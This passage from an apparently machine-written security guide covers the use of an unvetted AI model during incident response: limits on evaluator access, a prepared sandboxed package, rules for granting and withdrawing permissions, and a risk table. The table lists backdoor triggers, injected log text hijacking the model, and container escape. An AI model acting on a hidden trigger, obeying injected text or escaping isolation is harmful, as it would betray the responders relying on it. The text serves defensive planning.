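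Public scrutiny also takes time, and it helps mainly against malware that is easy to notice. Popularity in the first hours is poor evidence that a model is free of even that kind. Hive Security describes a repository impersonating OpenAI that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before its removal. Its loading script installed a program that stole data from Windows machines.

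Outside evaluators bring skills that a security team may lack, but developers limit their time and access. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework for government testing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft had allowed 90 days and some companies wanted 14. The limit seems to reflect negotiation at least as much as any estimate of how long testing takes.

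Thirty days is enough for useful behavioural tests, since CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. But according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order's benchmarking is classified and measures advanced cyber capabilities. The results wouldn't reveal a secret trigger, and a private security team might never see them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers.

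Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The range was this wide after about 28 person-weeks of work, and the rate of improvement is much easier to measure than the absence of a backdoor.

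Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted material, so readers can at least see where they have to trust METR.

OpenAI offers narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, the same length as the schedule above. From early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning and review selected alignment tests. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models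 that OpenAI keeps internal, and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme with Sam Altman's earlier promise of "employee level" access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger effort, in which six people are working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the developer's controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed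 the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

Outside evaluators can also lose access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get new models from either company to test. A security team that plans to rely on an outside evaluation should therefore confirm that the evaluation exists, covers its exact model and addresses the fault it is worried about.

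Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished checkpoint is insufficient, because some dangerous incidents occur earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the intrusion at Hugging Face supports it. The argument applies less to someone who downloads a model, because they will run the finished checkpoint, but Apollo's concern that models may recognise a test still applies.

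### Preparing before an incident

Restricted access had a higher expected cost than immediate full access in two rows of the cost comparison because it took three hours to set up. A prepared team could start in about 15 minutes, since checking the stored files takes four minutes, loading the weights takes at least another four, and an automated set of isolation tests takes about half a minute. Where delay costs $200,000 an hour, the expected cost of restricted access then falls from $620,000 to $70,000, compared with $500,000 for immediate full access. In the last row, it falls from $30,200 to $2,700, compared with $5,000 for immediate full access.

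Hugging Face advises vetting a model in advance, and SANS makes the point more bluntly: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." An exception lets a team skip its usual checks, but it doesn't show whether the model can do the work.

The stored package should contain everything that affects how the model runs:

- the weights, settings and reviewed chat template, with the team's signature over all of them
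- the inference server and its dependencies, fixed at known versions
- a micro-VM image with no network card, and its isolation tests
- the spot check, with its answers and pass mark
- the names of the people who can start and stop the model

The best rehearsal uses the real log of an old incident, after staff have revoked every credential in it. Responders already know what happened, so they can count the credentials the model misses. They can also time the work from the decision to use the model to its first useful finding, and see whether the model refuses the job because the log contains real attack code. The log should stay on the isolated machine because it may still contain customer data.

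A stored package can go out of date even though its weights don't change. New flaws may appear in the server software, so someone has to update the software and repeat the isolation and spot checks. The spot check should include dates up to the next scheduled review. A quarterly exercise would cover the update and the checks, and give new staff practice.

Commercial models are another option if the team arranges access in advance. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that the company this year began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. The security company PromptArmor notes that Anthropic also runs a programme for vetted defenders, but says such programmes often cover only some of a provider's models. PromptArmor says it is unclear whether they would have solved Hugging Face's problem. A team can check whether a programme would work for it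 by submitting old attack logs before it needs the service.

A hosted model may be stronger and saves the team from running a large one, but using it sends the log and any credentials in it to another company. SANS also advises treating hosted AI as a service that may fail during an incident. A team with enough money and staff should therefore arrange both a local and a hosted model, using the local one for raw logs and the hosted one for material with the secrets removed.

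### Widening, renewing and withdrawing access

The team should widen access one permission at a time, and only when the job requires that permission, the tests for it have passed, and the team could tolerate the worst outcome if the model has a backdoor. Three days of reading logs accurately is no evidence of how a model would behave with permission to change login rules.

A period without incident is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model makes 2,000 tool calls in a day and none is harmful, the rule of three gives about 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful calls in similar work is below 0.15 per cent. But the model could still cause harm in response to a trigger that didn't appear that day. Access should therefore expire automatically, and the person who renews it should confirm that the job still needs it, the files still match their recorded hashes and no alerts remain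 unexplained.

Withdrawing access needs much less evidence than granting it, because the team can restore access later. The post-mortem that SANS describes recommends named human owners for agents and pre-approved authority to shut the agents down. The person on duty can then stop the model without convening a meeting. Staff should also agree beforehand which events require action.

| Event | Response |
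|---|---|
| The model tries to use or send a fake credential | End its use for good and keep the record |
| A script tries to open a network connection | Pause and read the script, which may only be looking for a software update |
| A file's hash no longer matches | Stop, investigate the change and reload from the signed package |
| A publisher or hub issues a warning about the model or its base | Pause until someone has checked whether the warning covers these files |
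| The model misses more known entries than the pass mark allows | Stop relying on its lists and repeat the affected work by hand |
| The job ends | Stop the model and revoke all its access |

Stopping the model doesn't undo decisions based on its output. The case file should mark which findings came from the model so that staff can find and recheck those decisions. They should start with systems the team left running or credentials it left active because the model had described them as safe.

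### A one-page record of open risks

Oxford's checklist includes an owner, an approved use, an approved version, a risk rating and a review date. A record for urgent work should also list the unfinished checks and the limit that contains each risk. The top of the page identifies the files by address, revision and hash, then lists the permissions, when they expire and who can stop the model. The rest could look like this invented example, written at the end of the four-hour schedule.

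| Open risk | Evidence so far | What limits the harm | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a secret trigger | No obvious trigger among the recited strings; no known test can rule one out | No network, no live credentials, read-only copy | None available; incident lead accepts the risk until 18:00 |
| No publisher's signature found | Hashes recorded on download | Team loads only the recorded files | Platform engineer asks NVIDIA to confirm the hashes by tomorrow |
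| Compressed copy works less well than the original | 150 clean runs | People check important findings | Platform engineer compares it with the FP8 release within a day |
| Model omits a stolen credential | Found all known entries in the test log | Staff revoke every credential the compromised machines could reach | Second responder lists one machine's credentials by hand on day three |
| Text in the log hijacks the model | No successful hijack in the spot check | Findings leave as plain text; model can't change any system | Analyst adds harder examples to tonight's runs |
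| Model escapes from the container | All attempts to connect out failed | Model can't run scripts; machine holds no credentials | Security engineer moves the work to a micro-VM today |
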